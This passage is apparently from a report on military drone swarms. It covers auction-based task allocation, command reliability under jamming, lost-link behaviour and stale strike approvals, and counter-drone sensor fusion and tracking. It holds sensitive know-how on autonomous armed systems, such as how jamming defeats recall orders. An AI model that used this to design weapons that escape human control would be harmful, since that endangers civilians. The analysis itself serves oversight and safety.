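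The rule about dropping later areas matters when bundles are longer. If C had planned to search Centre and then South, it might have bid only 35 for South, because it would arrive late with a low battery. Once it loses Centre, it can fly straight to South, so it has to calculate a new bid.

The auction's total is five points short of the planner's 215. B wins Centre because it bids the highest, and the procedure never compares what each drone would lose by going elsewhere. C loses 35 points by moving to South, while B would have lost only 30.

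A commander who knows the scores can work out this result in advance. Even without them, she can expect one drone in each area, provided the messages get through. But there is no complete plan to read until the drones agree on one, and a small change in the scores can alter it. If C had scored 81 in Centre instead of 75, B and C would have swapped areas.

### One lost message

Suppose B's message with the bid of 80 never reaches C. In the original algorithm this does little harm, because the drones keep exchanging their tables and C will probably receive the bid in the next round. But this repetition uses bandwidth, so designers have good reason to reduce it. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a version of CBBA that sends messages only when something has changed. This version reduced communication by 52% and divided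 the tasks just as well.

Suppose our drones announce each change once and never repeat it. C's bid of 75 reaches B, but B's own bid is higher, so B's table doesn't change and B announces nothing. C's table still shows C as the winner of Centre, so B and C both fly there and no drone searches South. The total falls from 210 to 170, and if the boat is in South, the search fails even though every drone followed its rules.

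In a more careful design, B would take C's low bid as a sign that C had missed B's message, and would send it again. The asynchronous version of the algorithm, ACBBA, has rules about when to rebroadcast. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extended ACBBA for use in real time. The rebroadcast rules help, but *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) reports that earlier studies of ACBBA on realistic networks still found some tasks assigned to two robots and others to none.

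Lott and Honary tested six methods in simulations where four robots visited ten targets on a grid and some of their messages were lost. In one set of trials, the robots had to agree on the whole division of work before moving. ACBBA and two other methods became unreliable as communication got worse, but DMCHBA and HIPC stayed reliable in every condition. DMCHBA doesn't use an auction. Every robot applies the Hungarian method to the whole team's problem and then carries out its own part of the answer, so robots with the same information will reach the same plan without negotiating. In HIPC, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and uses messages to correct its predictions.

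When messages were lost, DMCHBA's longest route averaged 24.78 steps, only slightly more than the 24.49 of the best method on that measure. That method took over 200 times as long to compute a plan. On these results, an auction is not the obvious choice for a swarm likely to face jamming. Real jamming could be more disruptive than the simulation, though, because the robots' collision warnings always got through in the simulation.

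The robots in these simulations also relied on messages after takeoff. Each robot crossed a target off its list when it reached the target or received a message that another robot had. If that message was lost, the robot went to a target that had already been visited. In a search, the repeat visit wastes battery, but in an armed swarm it could mean a second attack on a target already destroyed, where people may be helping the wounded.

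### What the guarantee covers

CBBA guarantees mathematically that the drones will settle on an assignment without conflicts, with a total score at least half of the best possible. The number of rounds this takes is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of hops a message needs to cross the network. With three areas and two hops between A and C, the maximum is six rounds.

Even in simple cases, an auction can score little more than half the best possible total. Suppose drone D scores 100 in the East area and 99 in the West area, while drone E scores 99 in East and 0 in West. D outbids E for East, and E adds nothing in West, so the total is 100. Sending D to West and E to East would have scored 198.

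The auction's worst case is easiest to explain when each drone takes one area. Each winning bid rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, the one that used the winning drone and the one that covered the area it won. Neither pairing can be worth more than the winning bid, or the auction would have chosen it first. The best plan is therefore worth at most twice the auction's total.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most technical is diminishing gains, which means that an area must never become more valuable to a drone because of other areas already in its bundle. This assumption is easy to break. For example, two islets might lie 45 kilometres from base and 2 kilometres apart, each worth 50 points minus one for every kilometre flown to reach it. Either islet alone is worth 5 points, but once a drone is going to one of them, the other is worth 48. When bids rise like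 this, the drones can keep outbidding each other and never reach agreement. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which deals with satellites, handles the problem by adjusting the bids before they are sent. That makes agreement possible again, but the guarantee then applies to the adjusted scores rather than the real ones.

The messages must also get through eventually, directly or by relay, and the aim must be a high total score. According to the grouping paper, the guarantee is much weaker if the aim is to keep a total low, such as the kilometres flown. A commander who asks for the most area searched therefore gets a stronger assurance than one who asks the same software for the least fuel burned.

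The drones need accurate scores to divide tasks well. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) notes that CBBA still produces an answer when its members have different pictures of the situation. This is a strength, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. If false navigation signals make C's software calculate that it is already over Centre, C may bid 95 and win, and the drones will then agree on a bad plan.

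Later algorithms improve on the guarantee of half the best total score. According to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), one of them guarantees 63% when gains diminish and extra tasks never lower the score, and 37% when gains diminish but extra tasks can lower it. The speed of agreement probably matters more to a commander than the percentage. Tasks appear and change during a mission, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls the time the group needs to agree again critical to its performance. Until the drones finish bidding, nobody can be certain which drone will do which task.

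### Simple rules and emergent behaviour

Drones can also share out work without bidding or planning. Suppose the boat's crew may have reached land, and our three drones must watch a straight 12-kilometre coast. Each drone's only rule is to move to the middle of the stretch of coast that is closer to it than to any other drone.

Three drones take off close together at the western end of a 12-kilometre coast. The easternmost drone has nearly the whole coast to itself, so it flies east, which opens up space for the drone behind it. They eventually hold position 2, 6 and 10 kilometres along the coast, each watching a third of it. If the middle drone crashes, the other two move to the 3- and 9-kilometre marks and cover half each.

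No rule specifies thirds or what to do after a crash. Group behaviour that no single rule specifies is called emergent. Here, the result can still be worked out by hand from the rule and the starting positions.

The same rule can also work badly if the drones stop receiving each other's positions. Each drone's software then treats the whole coast as its own stretch and sends the drone to the middle. All three end up at the 6-kilometre mark, where they could collide, and both ends of the coast go unwatched. The drones are still working properly and following the same rule, but its designer didn't consider what would happen if they lost radio contact.

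With three drones on a line, a designer can check such cases one by one. Over open sea, drones following the same rule can settle into different patterns depending on where they start, and wind and patchy radio add many more possibilities. Engineers therefore mostly have to simulate the group.

When drones follow a rule instead of a central plan, a commander can often foresee the overall pattern, at least in conditions that someone has tried, but she may not know which drone will end up where. She also has no simple way to change the arrangement. If she wants two drones near a harbour at the eastern end, the rule doesn't let her order that. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich point out that changing a group's behaviour often means changing the rules on every member, which is slower than sending a new central plan.

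### Learned policies

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that computes a drone's next action from its sensor readings and the messages it receives from other drones. Training software produces the policy without hand-written rules, by running many simulated missions and adjusting the network until the group scores well.

A trained neural network can work where the situation has too many details for people to write good rules. Someone can run 10,000 simulated searches and tell the commander how often the drones found the boat. She can rely on that figure to the extent that the real sea resembles the simulated one, but she loses the ability to reason about a particular case. After the auction, an investigator can say that C went to South because B outbid it by five points in Centre, but can't draw such a short explanation from the numbers inside a network.

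A less drastic option is to confine the learning to one part of the process. The grouping paper mentions a version of CBBA in which a neural network helps the robots build their bundles, which reduced the average distance they travelled as the number of tasks grew. The robots still exchange bids and resolve conflicts by fixed rules, so a commander can expect one drone for each area. However, she should check that the network's scores have diminishing gains, because the auction loses its guarantee without them. The scores may lack this property unless the network's designers enforce it.

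### From an operator's words to tasks

All of these methods need someone to define the tasks and say how much each one matters. Today that usually takes a trained operator using a map and a menu. On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, announced prizes of up to $100 million for software that would do this from speech, text or touch, which they call an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as AI that translates plain English into detailed machine commands, so one service member without special training could direct a group of vehicles.

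Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the autonomous warfare group, wanted people to be able to give orders as they already do, in terms of effects, limits, timing and priorities. He also said, according to DIU (2026), that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That understanding is hard to keep when orders are given in plain language, because plain language is vague about quantities and task allocation depends on them.

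Suppose the operator of our three drones says, "Give the south priority." The software has to turn "priority" into a number. If it multiplies every score for South by 1.5, B's score there rises from 50 to 75, which is still below its 80 for Centre, so the auction gives the same assignment as before. If it multiplies by 2, B's score becomes 100, so B takes South and C takes Centre. The tipping point is 1.6, and we can't tell from the operator's instruction whether she wanted a multiplier above or below that. A language model may also produce different multipliers from the same instruction.

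Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose using separate layers to translate an operator's instructions into drone actions. One layer turns the operator's words into a short list of commands and checks them against the map and the drones she has selected. Another connects a phrase such as "follow the red sedan" to an object in one drone's video. The last gives each drone its own position when the operator sends several to the same point. In their 2014 system, drones sent to the same waypoint would have collided, so the software shifted each by a small random distance, which Krishnan and Ting now call a hack.

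They argue that layers let an operator see where a mistake happened. If a single large model goes after the wrong car, she can't tell whether it misunderstood her command, lost the car in the video or sent the wrong drone. The company Scout AI has taken the approach they warn against. Its Fury software uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and text and outputs instructions for the robots. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Fury has directed a ground vehicle and several drones on real hardware, with no script and no manual intervention.

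Krishnan and Ting make the better argument about finding faults. However, they offer a design without test results, while Fury has at least moved real machines. Even in a layered design, a checker can confirm that an order is well formed and that the drones can carry it out, but not that it is what the operator meant. A multiplier of 1.5 would pass even if she meant 2. Seeing the resulting assignment, with B in Centre and C in South, before the drones leave would let her foresee as much as she could with the underlying method.

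### What has flown

Most of the swarms reported in 2025 and 2026 flew in demonstrations, where nobody tried to jam them or shoot them down. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), the US Army launched drones from an uncrewed ground vehicle at its Grafenwoehr training area in Germany on November 12, 2026, and the drones struck a target autonomously. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美軍在德國實彈驗證無人載具 無人車發射蜂群無人機打擊* (2026), adds that another drone first dropped smoke grenades for cover, and that soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade took part and gave the engineers feedback.

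*US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) calls these coordinated strikes. The test is good evidence that the launcher works and that the drones can hit something on a range, but weaker evidence about task allocation. "Autonomously" could mean that the drones divided the tasks among themselves, or that each flew itself to a point somebody had assigned to it.

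*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported on November 10 that American uncrewed combat aircraft had flown together for the first time using Hivemind, software from Shield AI. Holding formation only requires each aircraft to keep its place relative to the others. The aircraft also carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range, which is closer to dividing tasks because aircraft in such a fight may have different jobs.

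Other projects are at an earlier stage. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let one operator control drones that work together, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Scout AI has released footage of its Fury software running a mock search-and-destroy mission. According to NextGen Defense, Fury confirmed its orders with a human and sent out ground vehicles, whose drones then looked for the target. One drone attacked while another kept watch and produced a report. Because the footage comes from the company itself, it shows that the sequence can work but not how often it does.

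The Pentagon announced on November 19 that its orchestrator programme had moved forward, ten months after its launch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the department's statement that the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles. The department will publish the results of the challenge only when it is over, so there are no public figures yet on how often the software turns an order into the right tasks.

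Combat use is much rarer. Krishnan and Ting, drawing on studies of the wars in Ukraine and Israel, write that small units in sustained operations typically have a dedicated operator for every drone. The best-documented exception is still the Ukrainian units that flew small groups of drones with Swarmer's software. The evidence for that case comes from a newspaper's reporting on one company's product, and it doesn't show how well the drones divided their tasks when links failed.

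On May 26, 2026, the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems wrote that drone swarms "are a long way from being deployed in reality". Its *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of controlling them and presents the company's own controller, which takes orders in natural language and leaves the drones to organise themselves. BAE has an interest in saying that others have not solved the problem, and the Ukrainian missions show that small swarms had already been used in combat.

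The statement is more convincing if "swarm" means what BAE is trying to sell, a large and varied group that takes a goal from one person and reorganises itself when it loses members. BAE says it is already demonstrating coordinated behaviour across several air and ground systems, and the Pentagon is still running a competition for similar software. There is no public record of such a group working in combat.

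## Keeping a swarm under command when links fail

An operator who has sent 50 drones to search a valley may need to recall them because friendly troops have moved in. Testers can measure the swarm's command reliability by sending such orders during trials and logging whether each drone carries them out in time. They also have to state which drones had to respond, by what deadline and under how much jamming, because a figure of 99% might otherwise come from easy test conditions.

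### The path of an order

An order goes through six steps: sending, receipt, authentication, interpretation, execution and confirmation. If each of the first five works 98% of the time, a drone carries out about 90% of its orders (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Testers need a log for every step to show which one failed, because a stronger radio won't help if the drone received the order but misinterpreted it.

A command can fail before it is transmitted. The operator may select the wrong drones, or the network may have no capacity left to carry the command. Ukrainian drones using Swarmer's software at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025).

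A drone can't receive commands when jamming drowns out the signal or a hill blocks it. A Ukrainian commander cited in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) said that his own side's jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

Drones that cannot receive the operator's signal may still get the order from their neighbours. Sycara compared two ways of spreading an order in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016). In flooding, each robot passes the order on, marked as the operator's. In consensus, the operator steers one robot and the others gradually adjust to their neighbours, without any sign that the change began with a person. In her example, flooding took 20 rounds and consensus took 4,000. Consensus tolerates errors better but is too slow for an urgent recall.

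Authentication checks that an order really comes from the operator. Typically, the message carries a code that only someone with a secret key could have computed. A drone with an outdated key will reject a genuine order, while one with lax checks may accept a forgery or a recording of an old order that an adversary plays back. Stricter checks reduce the risk of forgery but make a real recall more likely to fail.

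Robots in a swarm can interpret even a simple order differently. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated 40 robots that all received the same compass heading. Each robot had a different error in its sense of direction, so they set off in different directions and had to average their headings with their neighbours'.

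In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) distinguish direct control, in which the operator pilots a lead drone and the others follow in formation, from indirect control, in which the operator sets a goal such as a region to patrol. Direct control fails as soon as the lead drone loses its link. A goal still applies after the link is lost, but more abstract orders leave more to interpret, and the operator can no longer correct a drone that has misinterpreted them.

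A drone may be unable to carry out an order because it has too little battery left to get home or has already dropped its bomb. Execution also takes time and can go wrong in less obvious ways. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones hovering 100 metres apart that are ordered to move to 50 metres apart. If they start braking only when they reach 50 metres, they overshoot and then swing between 40 and 60 metres apart. With half the acceleration, they swing between 30 and 70 metres.

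To confirm that an order worked, the drone has to send a reply to the operator, and that reply can also be lost. If 95% of orders reach a drone and 95% of its replies get back, with independent losses, the operator will hear nothing from a drone 9.75% of the time. In almost half of those cases (4.75 of the 9.75 percentage points), the drone received the order and only its reply was lost, so an operator who hears nothing has little idea whether the drone is coming home.

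### Recalling 50 drones

Suppose the operator sends the recall once, and each of the 50 drones has a 0.95 probability of receiving it, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 receive it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. On average, two or three drones miss the recall and stay out.

Whether every drone must receive a message depends on the order. With the same radio, the probability that at least 45 of the 50 drones receive it is about 0.96. That may be good enough for an order to move a search to the next valley, but an order to cease fire has to reach every armed drone.

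If losses are independent, sending the recall three times makes it likely that all 50 drones receive it. Each drone has a 0.05 probability of missing one message, so it misses all three with a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125. The probability that all 50 receive at least one is 0.999875⁵⁰, or about 0.99.

Jamming breaks the independence assumption because it hits neighbouring drones together, and because a drone that misses one message will probably miss another a second later. The table shows the probability that all 50 drones hear the recall if the jamming lasts through all three messages. In every row, each drone has a 0.95 probability of hearing the first message.

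| How losses occur | One message | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone and each message independently | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| In five separate groups of ten | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All 50 drones together | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Shared losses improve the odds for a single message because the failures fall on fewer occasions, but repeating the message then adds nothing. A tester who measured one drone with one message would get 0.95 in every row and could not tell whether repetition would help.

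Repeating a command helps only if something changes between transmissions, such as the frequency, the route or the drone's position. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would need about 33 seconds to cross a jammed circle 500 metres wide. It could miss three messages sent within one second, but if the operator sent them 20 seconds apart, at least one would arrive while the drone was outside the circle. This spacing could delay the command by up to 40 seconds, which may be acceptable for a recall but not for calling off an attack.

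Relaying a message through nearby drones gives it another route. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones are less vulnerable to jamming because they coordinate over short distances. However, each relay and repeat uses network capacity.

### What a drone does without a link

A drone has lost its link if communication fails in either direction, even if it still receives every order. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for pilots, lists hovering, returning home and landing as common automatic responses. Military drones may also continue their task.

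| Lost-link behaviour | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the drone, and flying back may restore the link | Needs a good position estimate, and many drones may converge on one point |
| Loiter (wait in place) | The operator can resume when the link comes back | Uses up the battery, and may keep the drone inside the jammed area |
| Land | Ends the flight quickly | The drone may come down on people, in water or in enemy hands |
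| Continue the task | Jamming the link does not stop the mission | Nobody can correct or recall the drone |

No single lost-link setting suits every flight. Users of one small commercial drone must choose one of three procedures each time they switch it on, according to Topcon's manual. Under one procedure, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height stops, then flies straight home at its current height. This works well for one drone, but 50 drones doing it at once could collide over the launch site, so a swarm needs staggered heights or separate landing points.

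The choice also affects other air traffic. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* found that different makers and operators used different procedures, which made drones less predictable for air traffic controllers. In a later simulation for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, researchers recommended telling controllers about a lost link within two minutes and having the drone make no turns for at least four minutes after controllers received its route. A swarm commander also needs to know where drones that have lost contact will be.

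Combining lost-link behaviours is often better than choosing one. For example, a reconnaissance drone could hold its course for a minute, turn for home if the link was still down, and land only if its battery ran low. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance system with a "cruise control" mode that holds height, speed and direction, so a drone can fly out of a jammed area instead of crashing inside it. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) says it is technically easy to make a group of drones turn back or reroute when they meet jamming.

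Continuing after the link is lost needs far more justification for an armed drone than for an unarmed one, because jamming would then leave the operator unable to stop an attack. But if every drone returns when it loses the link, an adversary can end the mission by jamming.

### When an approval goes stale

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck at a crossroads at 12:00. The link fails at 12:01, and the drone arrives at 12:06. By then the truck may have left, a bus may have stopped beside it, friendly troops may have captured the crossroads, or the operator's superiors may have declared a ceasefire. Her approval was sound at 12:00, but she might not give it at 12:06, and without the link she cannot call off the attack.

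An expiry time limits how old an approval can get. If an approval had a 2% chance of becoming wrong in each minute, the chance that it was wrong would be about 10% after five minutes and 45% after half an hour. The real rate is rarely known and depends on the place, since a crossroads in a town changes faster than a trench. A five-minute expiry would rule out the attack in this example, because the drone needs six minutes to reach the target. The commander must then either accept more risk or renew the approval when the drone is closer to the target.

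An area limit stops a drone from pursuing a moving target into, say, a village. If the drone may attack only within 100 metres of where the operator saw the target, a truck driving off at 30 kilometres an hour leaves the permitted area in 12 seconds. But the limit doesn't protect a bus that later stops where the truck was, so the approval also needs an expiry time.

The two limits restrict the harm a stale approval can do, but the approval may no longer be right. The US Department of Defense requires a drone that can't keep within these limits to stop or get new input. Keeping within them also doesn't settle whether the operator's original selection still legally covers the target.

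Veto mode is riskier when the link fails, because the drone may attack if it receives no veto. One remedy is a regular signal that renews the drone's authority to attack, so that it stops if several signals in a row fail to arrive. An enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming the link, which a commander may find unacceptable in battle. But without such a signal, a drone in veto mode operates unsupervised whenever the link drops.

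In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the time between a human decision and a strike was long for some drones and short for others. Ukraine's security service said in a statement quoted by Janes that some drones lost their signal and used AI to follow a preplanned route. The warhead went off automatically once a drone reached its designated target. The risk from an outdated decision was probably lower than in the crossroads example, because the targets were large aircraft parked at military bases.

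The gap is usually much shorter with last-mile guidance, software that steers a drone through its final approach after a pilot has confirmed the target. One system that CSIS describes can lock on from a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. The situation can still change a lot in that time, but far less than during a long flight along a preplanned route.

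### One swarm with two orders

Jamming can also leave drones in the same swarm following conflicting orders. Suppose 50 drones are searching the east bank of a river when the operator orders them to search the west bank instead, but the new order reaches only 30 of them. The other 20 keep searching the east bank, and if they are armed, they may attack something the new order was meant to protect.

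In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, robots that stayed in contact, directly or through other robots, eventually agreed on a direction. When the swarm split into separate groups, each could settle on a different direction. An operator who sees only one group may see nothing wrong and have no sign that another is heading a different way.

When the groups meet again, the drones need a rule for choosing between the orders. A majority vote works here because 30 drones have the new order, but if only 20 had received it, the vote would restore the old one. Numbering the orders and having every drone follow the one with the highest number is safer.

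Numbering orders fails if more than one person or machine can issue them. While the groups are apart, a deputy leader on each bank might issue its own order 9. A standard solution in distributed computing lets a group accept new orders only if it contains more than half of the original members, which here means at least 26 of the 50 drones. Two such groups can't exist at once. But if the swarm splits into groups of 20, 15 and 15, none can accept new orders, and all must fall back on their lost-link behaviour.

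For an armed swarm, an order to stop should be exempt from this rule. A group of ten drones that receives a genuine order to cease fire should obey it, even if 40 others have not received it. A needless stop means a failed mission, which is usually easier to put right than an unwanted attack.

Verbruggen warns that repeated orders to regroup can break a partly fragmented swarm into more pieces, so the operator sometimes does better to wait.

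### Why a correct order can come too early

A swarm may perform better if the operator waits before giving the next order, an effect roboticists call "neglect benevolence". *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the effect and proves that it exists in a class of linear systems.

In two simulations that Sycara presents, a swarm did better when the operator waited before giving an order. In the first, the operator redirected the swarm as soon as a new goal appeared, and the swarm split, so only four robots reached the goal. When the order came later, all the robots reached it. In the second, the robots were changing formation, and the best time for the order was 20.6 seconds in, while 10.0 seconds was too early.

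Suppose, for example, that drones are 10 metres apart and have been ordered to spread out to 110 metres. Each second, their software changes the spacing by a tenth of the remaining difference, so the drones slow down as they approach the target spacing. The operator then decides she wants 60 metres instead.

If she sends the new order at once, the drones have 50 metres to go, and the remaining distance after *t* seconds is 50 × e^(−*t*/10). They need 39 seconds to get within a metre of the goal. If she waits, the old order moves them outward faster because its goal is further away. They reach her new goal of 60 metres after 6.9 seconds, so they are already in place if the new order takes effect at that moment.

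Here the benefit of waiting comes from the control software. An engineer could remove that benefit by letting the drones fly at full speed until they were close to the new goal. Sycara reports a proof that neglect benevolence occurs in every stable linear system whose rules stay the same over time. However, the definition requires only that waiting helps in some situations, not that it usually helps. Real drones with speed limits and collision avoidance are also not linear.

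The evidence from human operators is more mixed. Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. One condition had no delay. In the second, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots, and the operator's display ran ten seconds behind them. The third had the same delays, but the display also showed the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
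|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Heading orders given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, participants gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, which the researchers took as support for neglect benevolence. But participants also found fewer targets, so while the experiment shows that frequent orders can weaken a swarm's cohesion, it does not show that waiting makes the mission more successful overall. The predictive display brought performance close to its level without delay, which is the more practical finding.

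Delay makes it much harder to time an order well. If the best moment for an order is 20.6 seconds into a manoeuvre and the link takes ten seconds each way, the operator has to send it at 10.6 seconds, while her screen shows the swarm as it was at 0.6 seconds. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to get close to the best timing, and that a suitable display helps. Software on the drones could also hold an order until the right moment. It should never hold an order to cease fire, because stopping the attack matters more than keeping the formation intact.

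### Verbruggen's argument and the war in Ukraine

These problems are central to Verbruggen's 2019 argument that swarms strain human control. She argued that operators usually can't expect a reliable link to every drone and often don't know what state the swarm is in. They would probably choose from ready-made tactics, which reflect the designers' intentions more than the operator's. Some researchers she cites doubted that a person could always abort the mission if the swarm began to behave dangerously. She concluded that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or quick decisions, including many military tasks.

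The war in Ukraine has largely supported her point about links. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reported that jamming had forced drone pilots to rely on onboard AI to find targets. Communications problems also help to keep Ukrainian swarms small. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable links and saturated networks among the reasons front-line troops remain cautious about larger groups.

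But the main answer to jamming has been to make individual drones more autonomous rather than to use swarms. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. The use of autonomy spread quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, as quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, has since described large-scale use on short-range attack drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

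Drones in Ukraine still rely heavily on human operators. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots flew the drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy was probably not militarily desirable even if it was technically possible. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press called the targeting systems his unit had tested "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

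The CSIS success rates come largely from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from controlled trials. They also measure hits, not command reliability. A drone that strikes its target after losing the link has carried out its last order, but it could not have received a later order to stop. Better guidance can therefore raise the success rate while leaving the operator with less control.

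The swarms are too small to be a strong test of Verbruggen's argument. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's software cuts a crew from nine people to three and that a typical mission uses three drones, which is still one person per drone. The company has tested groups of up to 25 drones. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Swarmer's founder said front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with its software, but that total doesn't show how many involved a swarm.

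RUSI wrote in 2026 that swarms had not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, although it noted that one station can now control 100 drones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that, for interceptors, central control of several drones is closer to deployment than coordination among the drones themselves. Developers thus seem to be starting with centrally controlled swarms, which are easier to command but depend more on their links.

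Verbruggen was right about the links, but her wider conclusion looks too broad. A person can keep meaningful control over a jammed drone if they choose the target shortly before the link fails and the drone can't search for another. Nobody has shown that this works for a large swarm that divides up targets by itself. None of these accounts reports how often an order to stop reached every drone in time under jamming, which is the evidence that would settle the matter.

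## How a counter-drone system identifies a target and chooses a response

A counter-drone crew usually works close to its sensors and effectors, so a broken radio link is less of a problem for it than for the operator of a distant swarm. Its main difficulty is identifying objects. Suppose that at dusk an object three kilometres from a seaside airfield is approaching at 30 metres a second. The crew and its software have 100 seconds to work out what it is, whose it is and whether to stop it.

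### Combining radar, radio, sound and pictures

Radar will probably detect the object first, and dusk doesn't affect it, as *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) explains. But small drones and birds both reflect little radar energy, and birds cause false alarms, according to *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025). Other sensors help distinguish drones from birds. A radio receiver can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, and sometimes reveal the type of drone. A microphone can pick up the regular tones of propellers. A camera shows the object's shape if it is close enough and the air is clear.

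| Object | Radar | Radio receiver | Microphone | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | Small echo, uneven flight | Nothing | No propeller | Bird |
| Party balloon | Echo drifting with the wind | Nothing | No propeller | Balloon |
| Hostile drone on a stored route | Small echo | Often nothing | Propeller | Drone |
| Hostile drone with a pilot | Small echo | Control signal | Propeller | Drone |
| Friendly drone with a pilot | Small echo | Control signal | Propeller | Drone |

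With all four sensors working, the crew can tell the gull and the balloon from the drones. They may still be unable to tell the friendly drone from the piloted hostile one, because both could be the same commercial model.

Early systems with only one type of sensor raised too many false alarms, according to *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025). Engineers can combine sensor data at three levels. Data-level fusion merges the raw readings and keeps the most information. Feature-level fusion extracts useful details from each sensor, such as the pitch of a propeller and the speed of an echo, and feeds them into one classifier. In decision-level fusion, each sensor's own software assigns a label, and another program weighs the labels. This discards more information but probably makes mistakes easier to trace, because an investigator can look up the label each sensor's software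 assigned, such as "drone" or "bird".

Recent experiments support combining sensors. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion* reports that a neural network classified objects better when it combined radar and sound. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) describes a system that tracks drones with a radar and several radio sensors spread over an area. But *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of the field, found an urgent need for methods that work in real time in bad conditions.

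### Forming a track

One echo gives an object's position at one moment. To form a track, software has to work out which later echoes come from the same object. Most trackers do this by repeating three steps.

1. **Predict.** The track puts the object 1,000 metres from the runway and closing at 30 metres a second. One second later it should be at 970 metres.
2. **Match.** The radar returns several echoes. The software considers only those near the predicted position and picks the most likely one, here at 980 metres.
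3. **Update.** The new estimate lies between the prediction and the measurement, and closer to whichever is more certain.

The Kalman filter is the standard tool for the last step. In one dimension, it moves the estimate from the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is 970 metres with a typical error of 8 metres, and the measurement is 980 metres with a typical error of 10 metres. Then *K* is 64/164, or 0.39, and the new estimate is 970 + 0.39 × 10 = 973.9 metres. Its typical error is about 6.2 metres, lower than that of either source alone.

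The same weighting lets one sensor make up for another's weakness. At 1,000 metres, a radar that is off by one degree misplaces the object sideways by about 17 metres. A camera that is off by a tenth of a degree misplaces it by less than 2 metres, but cannot measure distance accurately on its own.

To keep stray echoes off the screen, designers usually require several detections, perhaps three in five radar sweeps, before the software displays a track. A stricter rule produces fewer false tracks but alerts the crew later.

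Matching echoes to tracks is the step most likely to cause errors that go unnoticed. If the approaching object crosses the path of one of the airfield's own drones, the software may attach each echo to the wrong track. Both positions on the screen will still be accurate, but the labels will be swapped, so the crew will see "friendly" beside the intruder and "hostile" beside their own drone.

### Telling friends from enemies

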